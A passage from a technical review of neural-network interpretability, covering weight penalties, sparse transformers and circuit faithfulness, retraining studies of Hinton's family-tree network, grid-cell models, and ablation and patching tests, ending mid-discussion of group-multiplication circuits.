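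Weigend and colleagues tried the method on daily currency exchange rates, and it left only one or two of the network's five hidden units. They had put all the inputs on the same scale, so the remaining weights showed which inputs mattered, and they concluded that the method makes a solution easier to interpret. If λ is too large, the method drives every weight to zero, so they started with λ at zero and usually raised it in tiny steps, lowering it when the error got worse.

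*Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1992) assumes less about what sizes the weights should be. Under its penalty, a set of weights is simple if it falls into clusters of similar values. Each cluster is a bell curve whose centre and width the network learns along with the weights. The penalty pulls each weight towards the centre of the cluster that best accounts for it, and pulls more strongly when that cluster is narrower.

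They tested this on a network that received ten random bits, together with the same ten bits shifted one place to the left or right, and had to report the direction of the shift. With only 100 training examples, the results on new cases were:

| Training method | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.3% |
| No penalty, stopping early | 83.5% |
| Weight elimination | 89.8% |
| Soft weight-sharing, ten clusters | 97.1% |

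In the shift network, the weights formed no significant cluster around zero, so the idea that a network contains many needless weights that a penalty can remove was wrong for this task. When Nowlan and Hinton trained a network to predict sunspots, the weights fell close to two clusters centred on zero, one narrow and one broad, much like the assumption behind weight elimination. These tests measured correct answers, not readability, but they show that a penalty's assumptions about the weights can fit one task but not another.

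Penalties can apply to activity as well as weights. In an experimental counterpart to the theorem on non-negative, low-energy codes, Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on data that mixed six independent factors. Each factor got its own set of units when activity could not go below zero and training penalised both activity and weights. Dropping any one of these three conditions produced units that mixed factors. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate the factors.

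In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) drew on the brain, where long connections use up space and energy. They gave every unit a position on a plane and penalised each connection by its absolute weight times its length. At intervals during training, they also swapped units within a layer whenever this shortened the connections. A swap makes the wiring diagram easier to follow but doesn't change what any unit responds to.

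Some of the resulting networks are very easy to read. A network trained to compute two formulas with no shared variables split into two separate parts. Another, trained to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², ended up with three active units in one hidden layer, one for each square. A network that learned to combine rearrangements of four objects kept nine active units in its input code, one of which separated the even rearrangements from the odd. A network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours formed three modules. Removing any one cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so all three were in use.

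The loss in performance was mostly small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and the clock and rearrangement tasks stayed at 100%. The error on one of the formulas rose about tenfold, though from a very low level.

### Answers as places

Harmonic loss leaves the hidden layers alone and changes how the network chooses its answer. In a standard classifier, each possible answer i has a list of weights wᵢ. The network multiplies these by the last hidden layer's activities h, adds up the products to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. A probability reaches 1 only if a score becomes infinite, so training keeps enlarging the weights. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, use the distance dᵢ between wᵢ and h instead:

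pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / (1/d₁ⁿ + 1/d₂ⁿ + …)

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the right answer, and the experimenter chooses the exponent n. If n is 1 and two answers lie at distances 1 and 3, their probabilities are 75% and 25%. A distance of 0 gives a probability of 1, so the weights can stop growing. The weights for each answer then represent the typical hidden-layer pattern for that answer.

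In one test, Baek and colleagues trained standard and harmonic versions of a layered network and of a small transformer on a family task called "genealogy learning". The task used a single tree of 127 individuals, in which everyone above the bottom level has exactly two children, and the relationships were parent, grandparent and sibling. Unlike Hinton's family task, it had no marriages, sexes or second family, so the networks could discover levels and branches but not nationality. Baek and colleagues report that only the harmonic layered network recovered the tree.

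All four networks had weight decay and a further penalty on their input codes, so decay alone was not enough to produce the tree. But the evidence is a plot of the first two principal components of each network's input codes. The plot shows patterns across 16 numbers and doesn't show that any single unit marks a level or a branch. A loss based on distances also rewards codes in which distance is meaningful, and such codes look tidy in this kind of plot.

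Switching to harmonic loss barely affected performance. With harmonic loss, a network with a single layer of weights identified 92.49% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92.50% without it, and its weights looked like blurred pictures of the digits. A version of GPT-2 trained with harmonic loss ended with a prediction error of 3.146, compared with 3.159 for the standard version, but its learning rate was ten times higher, which may have helped. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) tests other measures of distance and describes existing research on harmonic loss as limited in scope.

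### Networks made almost entirely of zeros

The most drastic method is to remove most of the model's weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

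To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the model that can do the task when everything else is frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models with the same prediction error.

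The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first unit to find where the quotation began and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Like Hinton's units, these were learned without anyone labelling the feature for the model.

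Sparse training also makes individual weights easier to explain, though most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on fresh text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of the OpenAI models had a reliable explanation, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

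Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. A post about the same work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train special models a downside that the team accepted to get clean circuits.

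### Whether the penalty creates the tidiness

A penalty changes which network training produces. The readable network may work differently from the one that the same examples would have produced without the penalty. If people use the unpenalised network, an explanation of the readable one may not apply to it.

Weight decay probably changed which features Melz's reconstruction of the family-tree network learned, rather than only making them easier to read. The reconstruction could answer held-out questions about the Italian family only when he trained it with decay, and two networks that differ so much on new questions have probably not learned the same features. This is evidence against the broader idea that back-propagation finds such features without help. It doesn't count against Hinton's account of his own network, since he trained it with decay and described the result.

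Some of the tidiness can also come from the method used to search for circuits. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on three tasks in ordinary English and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 parts and was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts.

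Other circuits misrepresented the model they came from. One unit responded to women's names inside the circuit but to men's names in the full model. In another test, the full model chose correctly between "him" and "her" 81% of the time when both people in the sentence had the same sex. Many of the circuits extracted from it were almost always wrong on these sentences. The search had used only sentences with one man and one woman, so it found a rule that works only for those. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

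A related problem affects *cross-layer transcoders*, separate networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model using readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy model with known workings. The transcoders replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the toy model's behaviour but hid how it worked.

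Even a truly sparser network may not have simpler circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, then trained them further to recover their accuracy. The weights fell into more clearly separated groups. The circuits for recognising particular kinds of object had about a third and a ninth as many weights as before, respectively, but only because there were fewer weights throughout the network. These circuits contained slightly more units than those in the dense model.

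Gao and colleagues' figure of 16 counts connections, so the same doubt applies to it. But Drori counted units and still found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. Training a network to be sparse from the start may therefore have an effect that cutting weights afterwards does not.

Defenders of penalties can reply that ordinary networks are tidier than the objection assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of the models' workings as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Those models were trained without a special penalty for tidiness.

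To link the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark in place of a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The sparse model in these tests had learned to imitate the dense one, so the results give little evidence about sparse models trained on their own.

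Another result avoids this problem. To predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two, one sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists. It does, and so do dense models of similar ability. Studying the sparse model thus led to a correct prediction about dense models that had no part in its training. This doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since any method that averages over the text would have the same weakness.

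A more conclusive test would compare pairs of networks that start from the same random weights and receive the same examples, one with the penalty and one without. Both should train until they reach the same error, since a fixed number of passes through the examples would leave them at different stages. If the penalty comes with extra training, as it did for Zhang's image classifiers, the comparison also needs a network that gets the extra training without the penalty. Zhang found that the extra training alone changed several measures of readability about as much as removing weights did.

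For the family trees, this would mean looking for nationality in a network trained without decay, along any direction across the six person units, not just in single units. The experimenter would then patch that direction, replacing an English person's value with the Italian counterpart's. If the answer switches to the Italian family both in this network and in one trained with decay, decay only gathered an existing feature into one unit. If it switches only in the network with decay, the penalty helped create the feature. One pair of networks would not be enough, since two runs without any penalty can also differ, but a network with 576 weights is quick to train many times.

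## Training again to see whether the same features return

Training the network again from new random weights directly tests whether the same features return. Two runs are not enough, because a feature that develops in only half of all runs will still appear in both a quarter of the time. If a feature appears in ten out of ten runs, its true rate is probably at least 74%, because a lower rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

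Counting like this requires a way to recognise the same feature in another network. Hidden units have no fixed order, so unit 1 in one run may correspond to unit 5 in the next. A distinction that one unit represented in the first run may also be spread over several units in the second.

### Matching one network with another

To find individual units that correspond, a researcher can use *correlation matching*, which means giving both networks the same inputs, correlating every unit in one with every unit in the other, and pairing the units that correlate most strongly. The sign of the correlation usually doesn't matter, since a unit that is active for English people registers the same distinction as one that is active for Italians. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues matched image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, and found that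 some features returned reliably but others did not. In *Semantic Convergence* (2025), Son, Rathore and colleagues used the same method to pair sparse-autoencoder features from two language models of different sizes.

A *similarity index* compares whole layers at once. A common one is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let S(A, B) be the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in layer A and every unit in layer B. Then

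CKA = S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) × S(B, B)).

CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one correlates with any unit in the other.

*Stitching* joins the first part of one network to the last part of another. The researcher freezes both parts and trains only a simple translation between them, usually an *affine* one, which uses only weighted sums of the activities plus constants. If the combined network still answers correctly, the first part carries the information the last part needs, in a form that weighted sums can extract.

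These methods can give very different results for the same pair of networks:

| Networks compared | Correlations of the best-matched units | CKA | Affine stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary network and its rotated version | 0.80, 0.61 | 1 | Works perfectly |
| Two runs of the four-person network | 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | Loses generation |

In the first row, neither unit has a close partner, although the two layers contain the same information. Something similar may happen in real networks. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, describes two transformers with the same design and training task but different starting weights. Their internal codes differed by a rotation that looked completely random.

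The second row uses the invented network for Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Suppose one run develops a generation unit and the other develops the crossed unit, and each also develops two identical family units. The generation feature has not recurred, and correlation matching shows this clearly. CKA is still 0.8, because the family units account for most of the activity in both networks.

Stitching the second run's first half to the first run's second half also shows the loss. No weighted sum of the family and crossed units gives generation, so the stitched network can identify the family but not which member is the answer. A more flexible translation would hide the loss if it could multiply the two units' activities, each measured from its average of 0.5. The product would be 0.16 for both parents and −0.16 for both children. The stitched network would then answer correctly, but only because the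 translation had computed generation.

### The family trees after 1986

Later researchers gave Hinton's family trees to several other systems, which makes it possible to compare both their scores and their features.

Quinlan's rule learner, FOIL, can define a relationship only in terms of the relationships it is given, so it cannot add a concept such as generation. It also doesn't need the concept of nationality, because the variables in its rules can stand for anyone in either family.

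Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, replaced the layers of the 1986 network with simple algebra. Each person is a point v in a space of, for example, three dimensions, and each relationship is a matrix R that should move a person's point to the point for the answer. If a is Colin and R is "has-father", then Ra should land on James. Training that only shrank the distance between Ra and the right answer b would usually collapse everything to zero, so at first it maximises the probability

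P(b | Ra) = exp(−|Ra − b|²) / Σᵢ exp(−|Ra − vᵢ|²),

where the sum runs over all 24 people. This pulls Ra towards the right person and away from the others. Training then gradually reduces the influence of the denominator, so that closeness to the right answer becomes the real goal.

With 28 of the 112 facts held out, the system could generally complete all 112. The scoring was more lenient than Hinton's, though. The system gave only one answer to each question, and for the 16 facts about uncles and aunts, either correct person was accepted. If the training set included the fact that Jennifer is Colin's aunt but not the fact that Margaret is, answering "Jennifer" would count as a success on the held-out fact.

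Paccanaro and Hinton also set a harder test, in which the system had to recognise questions with no answer, such as who Christopher's father is. They trained it on 88 facts, used 12 more facts and 12 unanswerable questions to tune its "don't know" response, and kept another 12 facts for testing. On the test facts it favoured the right person, though it sometimes gave "don't know" some probability. On unanswerable questions it almost always gave "don't know" a probability of 1.

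In the run Paccanaro and Hinton illustrate, which used all 112 facts, English and Italian people occupy separate regions, and the third coordinate is almost a marker of nationality. The method does not favour giving nationality its own coordinate, because rotating every point by a matrix Q and changing each R to QRQᵀ leaves all the distances, and so the answers, unchanged. They report that different starting points generally led to different solutions, which almost always generalised equally well.

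Randall O'Reilly and Yuko Munakata used a larger network in a simulation for their 2000 textbook. According to the documentation of the current version, pkg.go.dev's *family_trees* (2023), the network usually learns the task in 20 to 50 passes through the data. Its central layer groups questions mainly by the relationship they ask about, with niece next to nephew and brother next to sister. The first two principal components can separate relationships by relative age and by sex, although the pattern varies with the starting weights. People in similar positions in the tree also tend to be near each other, but less systematically.

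The untrained network already has a good deal of this structure, because questions about the same relationship share an input unit. The documentation suggests that Hinton's much smaller hidden layers and much longer training forced his network to develop more systematic features. The simulation tests the network on all 100 of its patterns, so it gives no score on held-out patterns.

Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, repeated Hinton's experiment and, like Melz, needed about 15,000 sweeps. He also trained a different network on analogies such as "Victoria is to Victoria and Penelope as Angela is to Angela and Pierro", without naming the relationship. Trained on 1,000 of the 1,008 possible pairings, it got the other eight right. English and Italian pairs formed separate groups in its hidden activity. This separation comes partly from the inputs, because both people in a pair always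 belong to the same family, so English pairs share input units with each other but never with Italian pairs.

In a harder version, Blank used six smaller families and never paired two particular families during training. The network then got 88.5% of 104 analogies between those two families right, compared with 2.8% for random guessing. When he removed every cross-family example from the original task, the network failed.

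An informal modern rerun, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, reports ten runs from different starting weights. Six learned all the training questions, and the ten runs averaged 1.9 correct answers on four held-out questions. In the one run whose units it shows, three of the six person units separate the English from the Italians, two follow generation, and three distinguish branches. Two of the nationality units also distinguish branches. These features were less tidy than Hinton's. The lack of weight decay may not be the reason, because the run also used a different family tree and different unit functions.

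| System | Held-out cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's network, two runs | 4 questions per run | 7 of 8 right |
| *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (FOIL), 20 trials | 4 questions per trial | 78 of 80 right |
| Paccanaro and Hinton, first test | 28 facts | Generally all right |
| Paccanaro and Hinton, test with "don't know" | 12 facts | All right |
| O'Reilly and Munakata's simulation | None | No score |
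| Blank, original families | 8 pairings | 8 right |
| Blank, families never paired in training | 104 pairings | 88.5% right |
| cybertronai, ten runs | 4 questions per run | 1.9 right on average |

The systems answered different kinds of question under different rules, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Nationality appears in every network whose person codes the researchers show, but not always as a single unit or coordinate.

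### One relation or eighteen

*Generalization from Starvation* (Baek, Li and Tegmark, 2024) describes a much larger retraining experiment on family relations, using the real family trees of the Kennedys, the Nehru-Gandhis and the Rothschilds. The network learns a list of numbers, or *vector*, for each person. A second part, the *decoder*, takes two people's vectors and gives the probability that each relation holds between them. The network can therefore name the relationship between two people, which Hinton's could not.

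One set of networks was trained on a single relation, "descendant of". When the vectors had two dimensions, the networks tended to arrange people so that everyone's descendants lay inside a cone starting from that person. All the cones had the same shape and direction. Once the vectors are suitably stretched and turned, a person is a descendant of anyone whose coordinates are both higher.

For example, suppose a woman is at (4, 4), her son at (1, 3), her daughter at (3, 1), and her son's son at (0, 2). The grandson is lower than his father and grandmother on both coordinates. His second coordinate is higher than his aunt's, so the rule correctly excludes her as an ancestor. The layout also guarantees that a descendant's descendant is a descendant, so the network doesn't have to learn those cases separately.

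Another set of networks learned 18 relations: the 12 from Hinton's task plus grandfather, grandmother, brother-in-law, sister-in-law, ancestor and descendant. Most of their codes developed features for generation and sex, regardless of the starting weights. Plots of the principal components also show siblings and couples grouped together.

To compare runs, Baek and colleagues fed one network's vectors into another's decoder and measured the accuracy. They first translated the vectors with an affine map plus a term for products of coordinates, which they kept small so that it could correct for only slight distortions. Accuracy was often very high between networks with different starting weights. For the cone layout, they also replaced the learned decoder with a handmade one that applied the two-coordinate rule.

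They started 200 networks for each tree and task, and analysed only those that reached 100% training accuracy within 3,000 steps:

| Family | "Descendant of" only: fully accurate | Of these, at least 99% accurate with the cone rule | All 18 relations: fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 | 52 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 | 194 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 | 85 |

The cone is a common solution but not universal, since only 46% of the fully accurate Kennedy networks passed the cone test. The finding about generation and sex also covers only successful networks, which made up about a quarter of the Kennedy runs on all 18 relations. The networks that failed might have learned different features.

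The appearance of sex here fits Hinton's explanation of why his person units did not encode it. In his task, the sex of the person in the question never affects the answer. In the 18-relation task, each person has only one vector, and the decoder must determine, for instance, whether that person is someone's father or mother. Two parents with the same children therefore need different vectors. Eight pairs of relations differ only in sex, from father and mother to brother-in-law and sister-in-law, so a single marker for sex helps with all of them. "Descendant of" applies equally to men and women, so a network does not need to encode sex to learn it.

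This comparison supports Hinton's reasoning without directly testing his prediction about words such as "spouse". The networks differ in too many other ways.

The decoder's size also mattered. A small decoder could not fit the training examples, while a large one could memorise them and do badly on new ones. Baek and colleagues suggest that at sizes in between, a shortage of resources pushes networks towards codes that generalise, which they call "intelligence from starvation". On this account, the features recur partly because the experimenter chose a decoder of the right size.

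### The Kennedys inside language models

Baek and colleagues then looked for similar codes in large language models. They asked a model whether one Kennedy had a certain relation to another and recorded its activity at the end of the first person's name. They did the same with invented families described in the prompt.

To compare a language model with a small network, the researchers kept only the part of the tree about which the language model answered questions reliably. It had to be right on every question whose answer was "yes" and on more than 80% of all questions. They reduced the language model's activity to ten principal components and stitched these to the small network's decoder. Codes from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored better than random codes, both for the Kennedys and for a family described in the prompt.

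The comparison with random codes is essential because an affine translation from ten components can place up to 11 people at any positions, so even meaningless codes can score well on a small tree. If the model's activity scores better than random codes, it contains some useful information about the family, but the model and the small network may still organise that information differently.

In the language models, the first principal component often encoded sex, and later ones held some information about which generation a person belonged to. But first names such as "Rose" and "John" already reveal sex, and the models' training text mentions these people in many other contexts. The small networks lacked these clues because their vectors started as random numbers. The same feature can therefore come from family relations in the small networks and from names in the language models. Baek and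 colleagues could not explain how networks handle complicated relations such as uncle or brother-in-law, which the language models often got wrong when answering without written reasoning.

They also stitched whole language models together, including some from different model families. The combined models wrote slightly worse text than the originals. The middle layers were the easiest to connect, and the input layer was extremely hard to connect to any other part. This suggests that the models process text in similar stages, but it gives little evidence of how they represent family trees.

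A later version of the study, *Investigating Representation Universality*, reports a search for a tree-like code in five language models and adds tests of the code's effect on the models' answers. It concludes, more cautiously than the earlier version, that such codes are hard to study because nobody knows what the correct one looks like.

### Units that depend on the answer code

Models of navigation provide the strongest case against expecting features to recur. Mammals have *grid cells*, nerve cells that fire whenever the animal reaches one of many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Several research groups reported that similar units develop in networks trained on *path integration*, which means tracking one's position from one's speed and direction.

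Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on this task in 2022. They varied the design, the unit functions, the training settings, the starting weights and the way the network had to report its position. Most networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres in a square 2.2 metres wide. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted if just one unit scored high enough. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a broader search would probably have found even fewer.

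The way the networks had to encode position in their outputs made the biggest difference. No grids developed when the networks reported position as ordinary coordinates, or through output units whose responses each formed a smooth bump around one location. Grids developed when each bump was surrounded by a ring of inhibition with a particular mathematical form. The width of the bump also set the spacing of the grid, so the spacing was not a prediction of the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several earlier papers described one formula for these outputs but used another in their code, and that the published formula did not produce grids.

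Even a promising design's results could depend on chance. In one search of 1,086 runs, a single network did better than the usual grid-producing networks, but two others with the same settings and different starting weights did not. In MIT McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete explains that relaxing the requirements on the output units usually removes the grid cells, though the network still solves the task.

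Sorscher, Mel and colleagues make the opposing case in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. In their theory, triangular grids form when activity cannot be negative and the outputs have an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. They also report that their trained networks match recordings from real nerve cells much better than hand-designed models do. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), they reply directly to the criticism, arguing that grids develop under the conditions their theory specifies, so the absence of grids under other conditions is unsurprising.

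So both sides accept that the output code matters. Schaeffer and colleagues object that researchers chose it because it produced grids, and that real *place cells*, the nerve cells it is meant to imitate, do not have such regular responses. They also found that most networks did not develop clear grids in part of the range where the theory predicted them. A theory that identifies the necessary conditions would still be useful, but it would not show that path integration alone leads to grid cells.

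Changing the output code is therefore a useful test for other features too. NETtalk still separated vowels from consonants when Rosenberg gave each speech sound its own output unit. Hinton's family-tree network already had a separate output unit for each person, so its features for nationality and generation could not have come from the output code.

### The same picture from different parts

Two networks that give the same output for every input can still have learned different features. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 position paper, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Recording a hidden unit's value at every point produces another picture, which shows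 exactly what that unit contributes.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program made random changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary gradient-based training to make other networks reproduce the same pictures. The outputs were almost indistinguishable, but the hidden units were very different. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth without distorting the rest of the face. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts.

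They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute pieces of what should be one concept, such as the symmetry of a face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The researchers argue that large AI models may have the same problem, and that it could make them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

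The comparison favours the evolved networks in one respect. Each target picture came from an evolved network, after people had repeatedly selected changes they found interesting, while the conventional network received only the finished picture. A network trained on a single picture also gains little from learning reusable parts, whereas a feature for generation helps a network answer many questions about a family. The experiment shows that correct outputs do not ensure tidy features, but it can't show how often training on a more varied task would produce fractured ones.

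Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that larger models with broader training should grow more alike, because fewer codes can satisfy many tasks than can satisfy one. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* describes a theoretical result that gives this some support. It applies to a broad class of models that assign probabilities to answers. If two such models fit the data equally well, and the data are diverse enough, their codes must match up to a linear transformation. But practical models rarely fit equally well, and a linear transformation can still mix the features of individual units.

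The evidence that larger models converge also depends on how researchers measure similarity. EPFL's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that common similarity indices rise with a model's width and depth, even when the models are no more alike. After a correction based on randomly shuffled data, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

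## Changing a feature to see whether the network uses it

Similarity indices and probes describe a network's activity without changing it. To find out whether the network's answers depend on a feature, an experimenter has to change the feature and run the rest of the network with that change.

### Ablation and patching

To ablate a unit, the experimenter runs the network normally and records its answers, then fixes the unit's activity at a chosen value for every input. The later layers recompute their activities, and the experimenter compares the new answers with the old ones.

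The result depends on the value at which a unit is fixed. Suppose that a nationality unit has an activity of 0.98 for English people and 0.02 for Italians. Fixing it at 0 gives everybody an Italian's value instead of removing nationality. A network that relied on the unit would still get all 52 Italian questions right and would give Italian answers to the 52 English ones. Fixing it at the average, 0.5, removes the information, but that value never occurred in training, so the later layers may make errors for that reason alone.

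An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because another unit may carry the same feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention a further complication in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*: in large language models, some normally inactive components become active when another component is ablated.

Patching replaces a component's activity with activity the network produces on another input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter stores one component's activity on that sentence, then substitutes it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

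The same can be done for a direction across several units. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p be the amount of a layer's activity h that lies along it. Patching from input A into input B gives

h_patched = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

This can change the answer only if the activity along v differs between A and B and the later layers respond to a change along v. Incoming weights and probes give evidence only about the first condition, so they can't show that the network uses the feature.

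### What a unit sends on

In *Network Model of Shape-from-Shading* (1988), Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from shaded pictures. Many of its hidden units responded best to bars and edges, much like cells in the visual cortex, and an observer who knew only that would have labelled them edge detectors. But the units' outgoing connections showed how they contributed to the network's reports of curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a unit's function depends on its outgoing connections as well as its incoming ones.

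In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) measured a unit's importance by its *relevance*, which is the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Relevance shows how much a unit matters but not what it does. Removing every unit in turn is slow, so they estimated relevance from how fast the error changes when a unit's output drops slightly. They then removed the least relevant units to shrink the network.

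A unit that is easy to label is not necessarily important to the network. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers and compared the loss of accuracy with how much more strongly each unit responded to one class of image than to others. Units with a clear preference for one class were no more important to the network's accuracy than units without one.

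### The nationality test

Hinton's label for unit 1 of the family-tree network makes a precise prediction that patching could test. Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. Their Italian counterparts, Gina and Angela, are the aunts of Alfonso, who is Colin's counterpart. The test has four steps:

1. Ask for Alfonso's aunts and record the activity of unit 1.
2. Ask for Colin's aunts and check that the network answers Margaret and Jennifer.
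3. Ask for Colin's aunts again, but hold unit 1 at the value recorded for Alfonso. Leave the other five person units and the six relationship units at their normal values for this question.
4. Let the later layers recompute, and read all 24 output units.

If the label is right and the other units ignore nationality, Gina and Angela should switch on, Margaret and Jennifer should switch off, and the other 20 output units should stay off. A disturbance that switched on two output units at random would have a 1 in 276 chance of producing this pair.

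| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gina and Angela | The network uses unit 1 as a marker of nationality. |
| Margaret and Jennifer | Other units carry enough nationality to keep the answer English, or the network does not use unit 1 here. |
| All four aunts, or nobody | Unit 1 matters, but other units also carry some nationality. |
| Gina, Angela and Lucia | Unit 1 also helps to separate Alfonso's aunts from his mother. |
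| Unrelated people | Unit 1 matters in a way that the label does not predict. |

One question is not enough of a test. Every question about one family has a counterpart in the other, so the experimenter can repeat the patch for all 104 questions. The *interchange accuracy* is the percentage of questions that then get the predicted answer.

Two controls would make the result more specific. The first gives unit 1 the value it has for another English person, such as Christopher, and should leave the network's answer for Colin's aunts unchanged. The second keeps unit 1 at its value for Colin and copies the other five person units from Alfonso, which should also leave the answer unchanged. If the second control produced Italian answers, unit 1 would not be the only unit that carries nationality.

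Nationality is the easiest of Hinton's three labels to test this way. Changing Colin's generation value to that of a middle-generation person would produce a question with no right answer, because nobody in that generation has an aunt in these trees.

Rumelhart and colleagues did not report this test, and it is unclear whether anyone has published it since.

### Two explanations of the same shuffles

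Researchers have run many interventions on another small network and still disagreed about how it works. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There is always such a shuffle among the 120 possible ones. Mathematicians call the shuffles, together with this way of combining them, a *group*, and they call the combining operation group multiplication. The inputs are one-hot, as in the family-tree network, and each possible answer has its own output unit.

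Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Group theory provides ways to assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The simplest assignments, from which all others can be built, are called *irreducible representations*. On this account the network

1. turns shuffles a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b);
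2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab);
3. scores each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the inverse of ρ(c) and adding up the diagonal of the result.

For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. The network mostly used 4 × 4 matrices, for which the right answer scores 4 and an answer wrong by one swap of two cards scores 2.

The evidence looked strong. The 4 × 4 matrices and a second kind, 1 × 1, together explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. The 1 × 1 matrix is a single number, +1 or −1, that gives the *sign* of a shuffle, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 handled the 4 × 4 matrices, seven handled the sign and two were always off.

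Chughtai and colleagues then removed directions from the hidden layer. Removing the directions for the 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab) raised the error from its normal 0.00000238 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 120 answers (about 4.79). Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b), which the last step does not need, made no difference.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task but found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the single numbers for the sign. Instead, they noticed that most units sort shuffles into a few sets, called *cosets*, and give every shuffle in a set nearly the same value. One example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

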